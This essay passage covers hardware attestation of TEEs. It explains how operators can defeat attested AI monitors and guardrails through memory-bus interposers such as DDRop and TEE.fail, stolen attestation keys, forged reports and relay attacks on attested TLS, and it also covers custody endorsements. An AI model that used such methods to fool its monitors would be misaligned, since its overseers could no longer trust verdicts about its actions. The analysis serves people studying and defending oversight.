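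That argument is fair for a scientist who rents a virtual machine from a large cloud company, since the scientist can't control the company's hypervisor. It fails if the operator is the suspect, because a shop owner with their own server, or a cloud company that wants to pass off an altered monitor as genuine, already has the access that the argument treats as rare.

The claim about patching holds up better. AMD shipped fixes for StackWarp, Fabricked and BreakFAST before the attacks became public, and in February AMD (2026) disclosed another group of flaws found by internal and outside audits. A seller who enforces current minimum versions therefore forces the operator to find a new flaw or learn of one before the seller does. That is probably enough protection in the print shop case, because a better deal on paper isn't worth months of reverse-engineering a server chip. Without the version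 check, the attack could take little work, because researchers often publish their code, as Schlüter and colleagues did for Fabricked.

Researchers keep finding new flaws, however. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* describes a flaw in SEV-SNP's start-up from October 2025 that affected Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips. Including that one, researchers published at least seven software attacks on SEV-SNP in the 14 months to November 2026, or about one every two months. Fixing one attack often doesn't stop the next. Mior, for example, is unrelated to Fabricked and its fix, although both attacks corrupt the same table. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, counts more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed in a single round that November, some still without a fix. Most do not involve TEEs, but critical ones affected Intel's TDX software.

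Some of this reflects attention more than declining quality. Researchers at ETH Zurich contributed to at least six of the seven attacks (all but StackWarp), and found the interconnect attacks quickly once they knew where to look. Giersfeld and colleagues propose changes to AMD's design that would remove the underlying weaknesses, which could end this series of attacks. But if a small university group can find that many in about a year, a government or large company with a strong motive could plausibly have an unreported one. Minimum versions offer no protection against such an operator. Apple's requirement that at least two independent vendors vouch for sensitive components would help more.

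## What changes when the operator can touch the hardware?

Suppose the print shop's owner buys a server with a recent Intel or AMD processor, installs every update and keeps it in the back room. The paper seller checks all the version numbers, so the published software attacks no longer work. But the owner can open the case. Since 2024, researchers have published five attacks that use cheap equipment on a server's memory to defeat its TEE. Most of them exploit a weakness in the processor's circuits, which an update can't fix.

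A processor holds only a little data at a time. The rest is stored in memory modules, small boards that plug into nearby slots. Data travels between the modules and the processor over wires called the memory bus. The processor encrypts a TEE's data before sending it out because its designers assume someone may be watching those wires. An interposer is a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and observes or alters the traffic.

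### What server processors gave up

Intel's original SGX, for desktop and laptop processors, strongly defended memory against tampering. The processor encrypted each block of enclave data and added a code that exposed any alteration. It also kept a tree of version numbers for the blocks, with the top of the tree inside the processor. If someone put an old block back in memory, its version no longer matched the tree. This guarantee that the data is current, and not a replay of something older, is called freshness.

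Checking freshness took memory and time. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) gives the largest protected area as 128 MB, of which enclaves could use 93.5 MB. A server has to protect far more than that. According to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first released by Intel in 2021), each level added to the tree used for these checks multiplies the memory it covers by eight, but the processor may have to fetch an entry from every level to check a single block.

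In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe the change as a move from 512 MB of encrypted memory to 1 TB. Covering 2,048 times as much memory would have added about four levels to the tree that guaranteed freshness. Intel instead removed the tree from its server processors, so the only remaining delay is a small one for encryption. AMD's SEV-SNP doesn't guarantee freshness either.

Intel's server TEEs, like AMD's, also use deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), desktop SGX varied the encryption with every write, so repeated values produced different ciphertexts. Without that variation, an observer who works out what a ciphertext stands for can recognise the same value whenever it returns to that address. AMD's ciphertext hiding stops a hypervisor from reading the ciphertext, but not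 a device attached to the memory bus.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) compare memory without freshness to a locked notebook that has no page numbers or dates. If someone stops a new line from being written, the reader finds the old line, which still makes sense. In the shop's case, a monitor whose new running total never reached memory could approve a second $900 order, just as an obfuscated monitor could if it were run from a saved copy. But here the owner would be interfering with a TEE, which is meant to prevent such interference.

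Intel disclosed the trade-off. A table in Johnson and colleagues' paper shows that server SGX still protects the integrity and freshness of memory against software attackers, but not against hardware attackers. It keeps memory secret from hardware attackers only if they see the ciphertext just once, and not while the system is changing the data. An interposer on a running server captures the ciphertext continually, so it doesn't meet that condition.

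### From $170,000 to $159

For several years, people who built services on TEEs could reply that attacks on the memory bus needed a laboratory and very expensive equipment. The usual estimate, $170,000, was the purchase price of one model in Lee and colleagues' survey of commercial memory analysers. The survey also listed two others for rent at $6,500 and $8,000 a month, so the estimate already overstated the cost in 2019 for anyone who needed the equipment only briefly.

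The Membuster attack recorded which memory addresses an enclave used, since processors send addresses to memory unencrypted. From the pattern, it recovered most of the sensitive data that a spell-checker and a data store handled in a single run. It worked on a desktop SGX processor with the version tree in place, because the tree protects the data but not the addresses. Membuster broke only secrecy, but the newer attacks do more.

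| Attack | Platform | Access to the hardware | Guarantee lost | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster (2019) | Desktop SGX | Interposer on the memory bus | Secrecy of memory access patterns | $170,000 to buy an analyser; others from $6,500 a month |
| BadRAM (December 2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | One-time access to a memory module | Integrity, including attestation | About $10 |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Limited access to the motherboard | Secrecy and integrity | Under €50 |
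| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Interposer that only listens | Secrecy of the attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Interposer that only listens | Secrecy of attestation keys on Intel and of programs' signing keys on AMD | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | One brief visit to install an interposer | Integrity; on TDX also the launch measurement | $159 in parts |

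DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory, and today's cloud servers use DDR5. The five newer attacks also assume that the attacker controls the server's software, as an operator does.

BadRAM uses a memory module that gives the processor false information at start-up (SecurityWeek, *BadRAM Attack Uses $10 Equipment to Break AMD Processor Protections*). De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) showed in *BadRAM* that this defeats SEV-SNP's attestation. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. Many of the same researchers then built Battering RAM, an interposer that redirects memory traffic, to show that the underlying hardware was still exposed. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where several of them work, warned that someone with access to the motherboard could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

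WireTap, from a separate group at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered the SGX attestation key from ciphertext alone, without altering anything on the bus. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the group as calling the two projects "two sides of the same coin", because WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality and Battering RAM mostly breaks integrity.

Both attacks worked only with DDR4, but four weeks later TEE.fail, from the WireTap group, did the same on DDR5 with second-hand equipment, so moving to newer servers no longer avoids this kind of attack. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an overview by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, estimates about 15 minutes, compared with up to 45 for WireTap. Either time is short enough for a maintenance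 visit.

DDRop drops selected memory writes, so the processor keeps using old data. It is the first interposer to alter traffic on DDR5, and it runs at the memory's full speed. Earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the bus down, which made them easier to notice. De Meulemeester and colleagues told Intel and AMD about DDRop before publishing.

The drop from $170,000 to $159 somewhat overstates how much cheaper the attack has become. The $170,000 buys a finished commercial instrument, while the $159 covers only the parts for one device in a batch of ten, without research or assembly. But the DDRop team has released its designs, so the next attacker wouldn't have to repeat most of the research. The parts cost little more than a month's rent for the enclave server in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

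### One stolen key, any number of false reports

The seller still loses very little if the owner only reads the monitor's data. But someone with a stolen attestation key can lie about any program to every relying party that accepts the manufacturer's certificates.

Each Intel server platform has a key that Intel certifies. A small Intel enclave uses this key to certify the attestation keys that sign individual reports, and both SGX and TDX depend on this process. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key from a fully updated machine that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", its highest status. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign reports about software running on any computer, including one without a TEE. According to the Ritual employee's overview, one of their forged TDX reports contained nonsensical measurements and still verified at the highest level.

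If the print shop's owner had such a key, they could forge reports that pass every check the seller makes. The signature would trace back to Intel, and the owner would fill in the genuine monitor's measurement and the latest version numbers. A new nonce wouldn't help, since the owner could sign that too. The owner could also produce the reports on the office computer, without the server.

Intel usually recovers from an attack by issuing new microcode and then new keys, but this helps much less when the operator has physical access. TEE.fail works on updated processors, so the new keys would be as exposed as the old ones. Intel could revoke a particular machine's certificate if it learned that the machine's key had been stolen, but a thief who used the key sparingly might go undetected.

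DDRop reaches a similar result without stealing a key. On TDX, the researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded launch measurement with that of a trusted one. Intel's hardware then signed the false measurement. The operator has to keep using that server, but the seller still sees a genuine signature on a report that doesn't match the program running there.

TDX has an optional mode, cryptographic integrity, that makes memory harder to tamper with. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the researchers read a victim's memory and switched on its debug mode only under the weaker default setting. The stronger mode would therefore help a cloud customer whose provider wants to spy on them. But it doesn't stop operators from falsifying the measurement of their own virtual machine, which is what the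 paper seller has to worry about.

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor, with ciphertext hiding available, but they did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key. DDRop also interferes with SEV-SNP but demonstrates forged measurements only on TDX. These limits could somewhat reassure a seller, but only if the monitor kept no signing key of its own that the owner could extract and use to forge verdicts.

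### BuilderNet and Nvidia's GPUs

Chuang and colleagues tried their forged reports on services that people use. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, assembles transactions into blocks and handles millions of dollars' worth each month. Whoever assembles a block can profit by spotting a large purchase and buying first, which is called front-running. BuilderNet runs the software in TDX so that its operators can't see the transactions in time to do this. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract secrets from the configuration and front-run customers undetected.

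Flashbots, the research company behind BuilderNet, replied that the test used a non-production copy in a laboratory. The live service admits only operators in approved cloud data centres and checks their network addresses, so a forged report alone would not get anyone in. This is a good defence of BuilderNet, and the restrictions were in place before the attack, but it means that users rely on Flashbots' choice of operators and the cloud companies' guards as well as on Intel's hardware. A seller who accepted any valid report would not be protected by the choice of operators or the guards.

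The Nvidia demonstration matters more for AI. Chuang and colleagues attacked applications built with dstack, a Phala Network toolkit for running software in TDX. After breaking the processor's attestation, they presented a report from a confidential GPU in a different computer as their own. Two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

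The attack did not require breaking the GPU. The GPU's report was genuine, but the processor's TEE failed to guarantee the link between that GPU and the machine the user was talking to. An attested guardrail that runs its model on a GPU depends on the same guarantee. If the processor's key is compromised, a second report from Nvidia, even one with a fresh nonce, doesn't show that the guardrail's model ran where the user thinks it did.

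Secret Network, a third target, is a blockchain for private contracts. It had given every participating enclave the same master key, so one compromised machine could endanger the whole network. Chuang and colleagues took a private key directly from one node's enclave and used it to obtain the master key. The attack did not require the attestation key, so better protection for Intel's signing enclaves would not have prevented it.

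### Whose problem is physical access?

Intel and AMD don't regard these attacks as flaws in their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement confirms that the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, but treats such attacks as out of scope, as Intel had done with Battering RAM and WireTap. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its notice on Battering RAM, announces no mitigations because the attack lies outside SEV-SNP's published threat model. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces none for TEE.fail, for the same reason.

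Both companies had published these limits well before the attacks, so customers could have learned of them from the technical papers. But people buy TEEs for a broader purpose. Johnson and colleagues wrote that cloud companies would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data", yet the table in the same paper shows no integrity protection against hardware attackers. A cloud company owns its servers and employs people to open them, so if the promise excludes physical access, customers still have to trust the company not to misuse that access.

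Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Chuang and colleagues criticise blockchain networks that let anyone with a valid attestation report join from anywhere. These networks use TEEs explicitly to avoid trusting operators, yet the manufacturers expect the operator to provide physical security. Flashbots has acknowledged that a report looks identical whether the machine is in a major data centre or a garage.

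The manufacturers' position is easier to defend when the server belongs to a large cloud company. The Ritual employee's overview describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to get the equipment past those controls, install it on a live server and collect the data, and several people would probably know about it. If the print shop rents a confidential virtual machine there, the shop's owner has almost no chance of attaching anything to the memory bus.

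Dionna Glaze, who pushed for much of Google's openness about its virtual machines' firmware before leaving for Apple, goes further in a comment quoted in that overview. Glaze thinks it is a mistake to use confidential computing to avoid having to trust the host, since no layer of security has ever been unbreakable. In Glaze's view, the technology is valuable because it makes forcing a provider to hand over customers' data too expensive. A provider also has little reason to steal, because one whistleblower could ruin a business worth billions.

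This works for a customer choosing a cloud company, which has business to lose, but not for a small operator that runs its own server. Even at a cloud company, De Meulemeester and colleagues list several remaining routes to the hardware: rogue technicians and contractors, interposers planted while a server is being delivered, and governments that compel access by law.

A government agency that can compel a company to cooperate might not need an interposer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that US agencies issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The overview speculates that an agency could also demand processor keys from the manufacturer. This speculation has some basis, because Johnson and colleagues state that Intel keeps a copy of one root key from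 each processor and uses it to derive the key it certifies. The paper seller can reasonably ignore that possibility, but an AI company that uses attestation to reassure a foreign government probably can't.

### What new hardware could repair

BadRAM was fixable because it depended on false information at start-up, which software can check. Interposers that work on a running machine exploit the memory encryption itself. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode can't update the part of the processor that encrypts memory, so servers already in use will stay vulnerable until someone replaces them.

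As a stopgap, programmers can store a changing counter alongside each piece of sensitive data so that the ciphertext stops repeating, according to a news report quoted by a reader under Schneier's article. Using 64 bits of counter for every 64 bits of data doubles the space the data takes up. Programmers would also have to protect every secret worth stealing this way, including those in libraries they didn't write. The method is aimed at eavesdropping, so it would not restore a write that DDRop had removed.

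A better repair would be inside the processor. Peters, Alich and colleagues (2026), in *Counters and Nonces for Mitigating Ciphertext Side Channels*, propose using the spare error-correction bits in server memory. The processor would keep a random number or counter there for each block and use it in the encryption, so the same data would look different after each write. Earlier proposals of this kind were slow because the processor had to fetch the extra number separately. Peters and colleagues estimate an overall slowdown of about 2%, including some protection against altered data.

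If that estimate holds on commercial chips, manufacturers would have little excuse for keeping deterministic encryption. Freshness is harder to guarantee, because if a counter is stored in memory beside the data, the operator can restore old copies of both and they will still match. Desktop SGX avoided this by keeping the top of its version tree inside the processor, but Intel found checking every access against that tree too slow for servers.

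Some groups want to design new hardware from scratch to resist tampering by its owner. Flashbots supports the Trustless TEE Initiative, which aims to build open processors that people can inspect. One part of the project is a chip that would regenerate its signing key from tiny variations in its silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. That part alone is a four-year programme, and the full processor still needs a feasibility study.

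*TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for hardware fixes isn't realistic in 2026. Every network that responded publicly to WireTap and TEE.fail either already restricted who could operate a machine or began to do so afterwards. Several now try to verify that a server is in a secure data centre before they trust its report.

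## Which machine answered, and who has custody of it?

Checking that a server is in a secure data centre helps only if the seller is talking to that server. An attestation report alone can't prove this, because a dishonest owner could forward a genuine report from a well-guarded machine while answering from another one.

Suppose the seller decides that the shop's owner should never see the price list, so the agent and the monitor now run together in a confidential virtual machine in the cloud. The seller checks an attestation report, then sends the list to that machine over an encrypted connection. If the owner can present the machine's report but the connection ends at the office computer, the owner gets the list.

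Relaying does less harm to verdicts. In Jin and colleagues' system, the hardware signs a hash of each input and answer, so the seller can trust that an answer came from the genuine monitor, whichever machine delivered it. Relaying is dangerous when the seller depends on the connection to keep a secret or identify the sender.

### What ties a report to a connection

Most secure connections on the internet use Transport Layer Security (TLS). Each connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on secret keys and the server shows who it is by signing part of the exchange with a private key. Attested TLS adds an attestation report before, during or after the handshake. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden has led several studies of these designs using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks.

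Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* describes "diversion attacks" on Intel's RA-TLS and on a draft internet standard. The attacker sends the connection to a different machine that runs the same attested software. At the open-source developer conference FOSDEM (2026), Sardar traced the problem to two omissions: no ordinary certificate identifies the server, and the measurement doesn't cover its hostname. The seller might ask for a server in a Google data centre, reach one in the shop's back room, and receive a true report about the back-room machine.

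In a relay attack, the report comes from the machine the seller wanted, but the connection ends somewhere else. A toy version of the key exchange at the start of a TLS handshake shows what the report must contain to prevent this. Each side picks a secret number, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the other side the remainder. If the seller picks 6 and the monitor picks 15, they send 8 and 19. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, divides by 23 again and gets a remainder of 2, which is their shared secret. Real connections use numbers so large that an eavesdropper cannot work out the shared secret.

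Now suppose the owner intercepts the exchange, picks 13 and sends 21 to both sides. The owner ends up with one shared secret with the seller, 18, and another with the monitor, 7. If the monitor's report includes a hash of its shared secret, the seller expects the hash of 18, finds the hash of 7 and ends the connection. If the report includes only the seller's nonce, the owner can pass the nonce to the monitor and return the report to the seller, who sees nothing wrong with it.

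Many designs also put the server's public key in the report. The owner then can't complete the handshake without the matching private key, which is supposed to stay inside the TEE. But ordinary software in the virtual machine usually generates that key, and an operator might obtain it through a leak such as SKYFALL. Poor random numbers are another risk. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) points to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. Someone with a copy of the key can sign a handshake on any computer, and the genuine machine's report will appear to match.

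Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif to analyse seven ways to tie a report to a connection during the handshake, and found all seven insecure. The methods used nonces, a value derived early in the handshake, the server's public key, and combinations of these.

The order of events makes this hard to fix. Sardar (2026) distinguishes three levels of binding: to the shared secret, to the keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake, and to the keys that encrypt the data sent afterwards. The seller needs the third, because those keys protect the price list. But they depend on a record of the handshake that includes the message carrying the report. They cannot be computed until the report is finished, so the report cannot contain a value derived from them.

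### How the vendors answered

The researchers first reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025. It became public in March 2026, when it was listed in the CVE catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The attack breaks the assurance that the attested machine is at the other end of the connection. It needs no physical access, but according to the entry, the attacker must have extracted the server's temporary TLS key. Sardar and colleagues have published their formal models but not their working exploit.

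| System | Position by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the flaw and published a plan to fix it |
| Privasys | Published advisories and moved attestation to after the handshake |
| Example code from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | Archived in July |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published an advisory in July; still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues |
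| Meta's Private Processing | Still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues |

Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* accepts that none of the affected systems achieved even the weakest level of binding. Cocos AI later disclosed two more flaws, each scored 9.1. One let its verifier accept reports from AMD machines whose field for the caller's data was empty. Such a report doesn't even show that it was produced in response to the seller's request.

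Meta's case affects the most people. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists the company's Private Processing system for WhatsApp among those affected. NCC Group (2025) had spent 115 person-days reviewing the system, with attested TLS in scope, and Sardar notes that an extensive review of it by Trail of Bits missed the relay attacks. In September 2026, Meta was extending Private Processing to its AI glasses (Pogorelec, *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*, 2026).

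Sardar and colleagues compare their score of 7.5 with 5.9 for Fabricked and 5.3 for BadRAM, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for that conclusion because TEE.fail, which Intel and AMD treat as out of scope, has no score.

Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a reply from a company in the field, argues that the researchers broke a particular protocol construction, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. That is correct, so software updates can fix the problem. But the flaw could still send a customer's data to the wrong machine even though the chip worked.

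*Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026) suggests protecting the TLS key with SVSM, a security monitor that runs inside an AMD confidential virtual machine with higher privileges than the operating system. This would make the key harder to steal, but the report would still depend on the key staying secret.

Sardar and colleagues want vendors to attest after the handshake instead. The seller would complete an ordinary TLS connection, then ask for a report that includes a value derived from the connection's secrets. This adds an exchange of messages, but a host that must keep proving its state, as Spina and colleagues recommend, needs such exchanges anyway. Sardar helped write one of the proposals for this method, so the advice isn't impartial, but other participants in the standards process have reproduced the attacks. The proposal was still undergoing formal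 analysis in April.

### Where is the machine?

Even a perfect binding shows only that the report came from the machine at the other end of the connection. That machine could still be in the shop's back room, fitted with the kind of interposer that De Meulemeester and colleagues say takes minutes to install. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an employee of Ritual, points out that anyone can download the firmware Google publishes for its virtual machines and run it on a server at home. Until recently, the resulting TDX report looked just like one from Google's cloud.

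Timing the machine's replies would be too imprecise to locate it, so most proposals rely on a custody endorsement (a signed statement of who physically holds a given processor) or something similar.

The simplest check is to look the machine up in a list of its operator's hosts. Every Intel server platform has an identifier that appears in the certificate behind its attestation reports. Google now publishes a registry of its TDX hosts, where a verifier can look up that identifier. Flashbots added this check to its own verification software in August 2026.

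A list also limits the damage from stolen attestation keys. Intel's certificate ties each platform's key to that platform's identifier, so a key extracted in the shop's back room would be tied to a machine that isn't on Google's list. To pass the check, the owner would need a key from a listed machine.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) would let any hosting company do something similar in a standard format. The company first records the permanent identifiers of the processors it buys. It then signs an endorsement stating that it owns the machine with a particular resettable identifier. The hardware puts the resettable identifier in each report, and the verifier looks for a matching endorsement. If the company sells the machine, it performs a factory reset, which creates a new identifier that the old endorsement doesn't match.

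The endorsement depends on careful record-keeping. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* notes that a stolen server keeps its endorsed identifier if the thief restarts it without resetting it. A dishonest provider could also hand over endorsed machines deliberately. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) requires every endorsement to have an expiry date, but Intel's generator sets it five years ahead by default. The draft has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement. A server stolen in 2027 could therefore pass as a data-centre machine until 2031, unless the provider revoked the signing certificate behind a whole batch of endorsements or the verifier learned of the theft some other way.

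Bronk and colleagues leave each relying party to decide whose endorsements to accept. They also let one company sign on behalf of another, so the seller has to check both the signer and the named owner. Otherwise the print shop could set up a sham data centre and endorse the server in its back room. POE is also unfinished. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum, Benny_Intel announced the first release of the company's tool for generating endorsements, but that release only extracts the identifiers.

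### Joining two chains of evidence

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more demanding method called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It combines a report signed by the chip maker's hardware with one from a TPM that the data centre's operator has certified.

It is difficult to prove that both reports come from the same machine. In what Rezabek and colleagues call a "mix-and-match" attack, an operator runs the confidential virtual machine at home and forwards all requests for TPM evidence to a server in a real data centre. The chip's report and the TPM's report are both genuine, but they come from different machines.

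Their stronger design is for a customer who rents a whole physical server and installs the hypervisor. It links the evidence in five steps:

1. When the server starts, an Intel feature measures the hypervisor and the program that provides a virtual TPM, and records the results in the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match approved values.
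3. The physical TPM, which has the data centre's certificate, signs a digest of that key.
4. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the same key in its own attestation report.
5. The verifier checks that both chains lead to the same key and that the nonces are fresh.

The certificates identify the hardware, and the key connects the two reports. The verifier also compares the reports' software measurements, but a match doesn't identify a machine, because two servers running the same software produce the same measurements.

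Rezabek and colleagues prove that evidence that passes these checks comes from one physical machine, assuming the processor and TPM are sound and nobody physically tampers with them. They built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the later boot registers that the comparison needs, and many providers don't offer the necessary access to a TPM.

In a second version, for ordinary cloud customers, the provider runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker because it relies on the provider's conduct. Phala already uses a version of the idea, combining TDX reports with evidence from Google's virtual TPM for customers on Google Cloud.

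POE identifies the owner of the hardware but not the hypervisor running on it. An owner with a modified hypervisor on an endorsed server could still try attacks like StackWarp. The stronger version of DCEA would expose the modification if the seller knows the measurement of a good hypervisor. That version therefore suits a seller who distrusts the person running the server but trusts the company that houses it.

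An alliance also called "Proof of Cloud" sends people to confirm that particular processors are under a particular provider's control, which works even if the provider won't sign anything. According to the Ritual employee's overview, the alliance plans to add DCEA and continuous monitoring, but so far it relies only on human witnesses, who must check each processor individually.

### What the three big clouds let a verifier check

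| Service | Who signs for the code | What shows that the provider holds the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud with TDX | Intel | Google's host registry and the virtual machine's identity in the report |
| Google Cloud with SEV-SNP | AMD | No equivalent registry |
| Azure with TDX or SEV-SNP | Intel or AMD for Microsoft's layer; a virtual TPM for the customer's system | A Microsoft certificate for the virtual TPM |
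| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Amazon | The same Amazon signature |

Google now gives a custody endorsement for TDX. The Ritual employee's overview, written before Google's registry was available, found that Google alone among the three gave none with its TDX and SEV-SNP reports. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes two checks. The registry entry gives the zone of the physical host and when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. The report itself contains a hash of the project number, zone and instance number, so one customer's report can't be substituted for another's.

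The second check helps against relays only if the seller knows which instance to expect. Google's demonstration runs inside the virtual machine and gets these numbers from a local Google service, but an outsider would have to get them from the shop's owner and record them in advance. The sample registry entry also has no signature of its own, so a seller who later wanted to prove what Google had said would have only a saved copy.

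Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* shows that a verifier can check both SEV-SNP and TDX reports without Google's attestation service. The firmware is harder to examine because Google signs its measurement but hasn't published the source. The Ritual employee adds that Google's virtual machines accept unsigned hardware-description tables from the host, and researchers have shown that code in such tables can read and write a guest's private memory. Google could therefore interfere with a machine even if its firmware measurement looked correct.

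Azure was the first to have a custody endorsement, but its hardware report measures a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's system. Microsoft has published the source code for that layer, though outsiders cannot match it to the running version. Amazon's Nitro is the simplest to verify because one signature covers both the code and where it runs, but the verifier must trust Amazon for both.

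Smaller companies such as OVH and OpenMetal rent out servers with TDX but don't yet endorse them. POE could eventually put these companies on an equal footing with the largest clouds and give customers more countries to choose from.

### Does this only move trust back to an operator?

After reading the Ritual employee's overview, one commenter asked whether it meant "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?" There is much truth in this, because attestation was supposed to let people use a computer without trusting whoever ran it, but a custody endorsement requires them to trust the company that houses the machine.

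Flashbots answers that customers were already trusting the company that holds the machine to keep attackers away from it. An endorsement identifies that company, makes it accountable, and lets the seller reject machines held by anyone else.

The change is an improvement for the paper seller because the shop's owner wants to use the price list against the seller, while Google has no interest in the price of paper. Google could still cheat, but it would have to collude with a small customer for almost no reward. The argument fails if the cloud company is the suspect. When AVERI tested Google's model on Google's cloud, a registry entry from Google could not have given AVERI independent evidence about Google's conduct.

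Rezabek and colleagues, like Dionna Glaze, argue that large providers can be trusted because they would lose more from a scandal than they could gain by cheating. This is less plausible for a small hosting firm that a single customer could bribe. The argument also depends on the value of the secret, since Google would gain little from stealing a price list but could gain billions from the weights of a rival's best AI model.

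Reputation also restrains companies better than it restrains their employees. If a technician with debts causes a scandal, most of the harm falls on others. Rezabek and colleagues account for insiders who control the host's software, but not for a technician with an interposer.

Legal compulsion weakens the economic argument further, because a company that obeys a secret order may never face its customers' anger. The Ritual employee warns that a compelled provider could record data entering and leaving the TEE or alter the firmware it supplies. But national security letters can only be used to demand records, so forcing a company to change its systems would probably require a different legal power.

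A custody endorsement can't reveal such an order, and the machine would still be where the provider said it was. A foreign government that rents servers from an American company has reason to agree with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty" (quoted by Sardar and colleagues).

Using providers in different countries helps with some of this. If the seller needs only a correct verdict, it could have the monitor check the same records at two providers and compare the answers. A single government would then have to compel both companies to hide a false result. Copying the price list to both providers would increase the risk of disclosure, since either could be forced to hand it over.

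## How have checks on consumers' own devices held up?

A phone isn't in a data centre, and no hosting company vouches for it. Its owner can replace the software, open the case or buy more phones of the same model. Banks, games and other services have still used attestation to check phones for nearly a decade, so there is a public record of what happens when the person who might cheat owns the hardware. That record is also relevant to the paper seller, because the shop's owner could run the agent and its monitor on a phone, which probably has better attestation hardware than the office computer.

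### What the phone signs and who judges it

An Android app can have the phone create a signing key inside a TEE on the main processor or, on some models, inside a separate tamper-resistant chip called StrongBox. The private key stays in that secure hardware, which uses its attestation key to sign a certificate for the new key. A chain of further certificates links that one to Google. According to Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026), a relying party can learn from the certificate where the key is stored, whether the phone started a genuine operating system, how recent its security patches are and which app asked for the key.

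The app's identity is the weakest of these facts because it comes from Android itself, and Google accepts that the link between key and app is only as secure as the operating system. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) adds that the schemes phones use today measure software only when it loads. Spina and colleagues try to close the same gap on servers.

Many developers leave the judgement to Google through its Play Integrity service. It gathers evidence on the phone, and Google's servers return a signed verdict on the app and the device. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes three grades. The basic grade means the check ran on a physical Android device, even one whose owner has unlocked it. The middle grade requires a certified manufacturer's version of Android and a locked bootloader, which starts only that version. The top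 grade also requires security updates from the past year.

With App Attest, Apple's equivalent, an app creates a key in the Secure Enclave, the protected part of Apple's chips. Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app, and the app then signs important requests with that key. Apple extended the service to Macs with macOS 27 in 2026, so the print shop's office computer could use it if it were a Mac with Apple's full security settings switched on.

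| System | What the secure hardware signs | What the company decides | What the app's server should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android key attestation | A certificate describing the key, the phone's state and the app | Which attestation keys to certify or revoke | Certificates, revocation list, nonce, phone's state, app's identity |
| Google Play Integrity | The key attestation behind the verdict | Whether the app and phone are genuine, and the phone's grade | That the verdict matches this request and this app; which grade to accept |
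| Apple App Attest | Each later request from the app | Whether to certify the app's key | Certificates, nonce, app's identity, and a counter that must rise with every signature |

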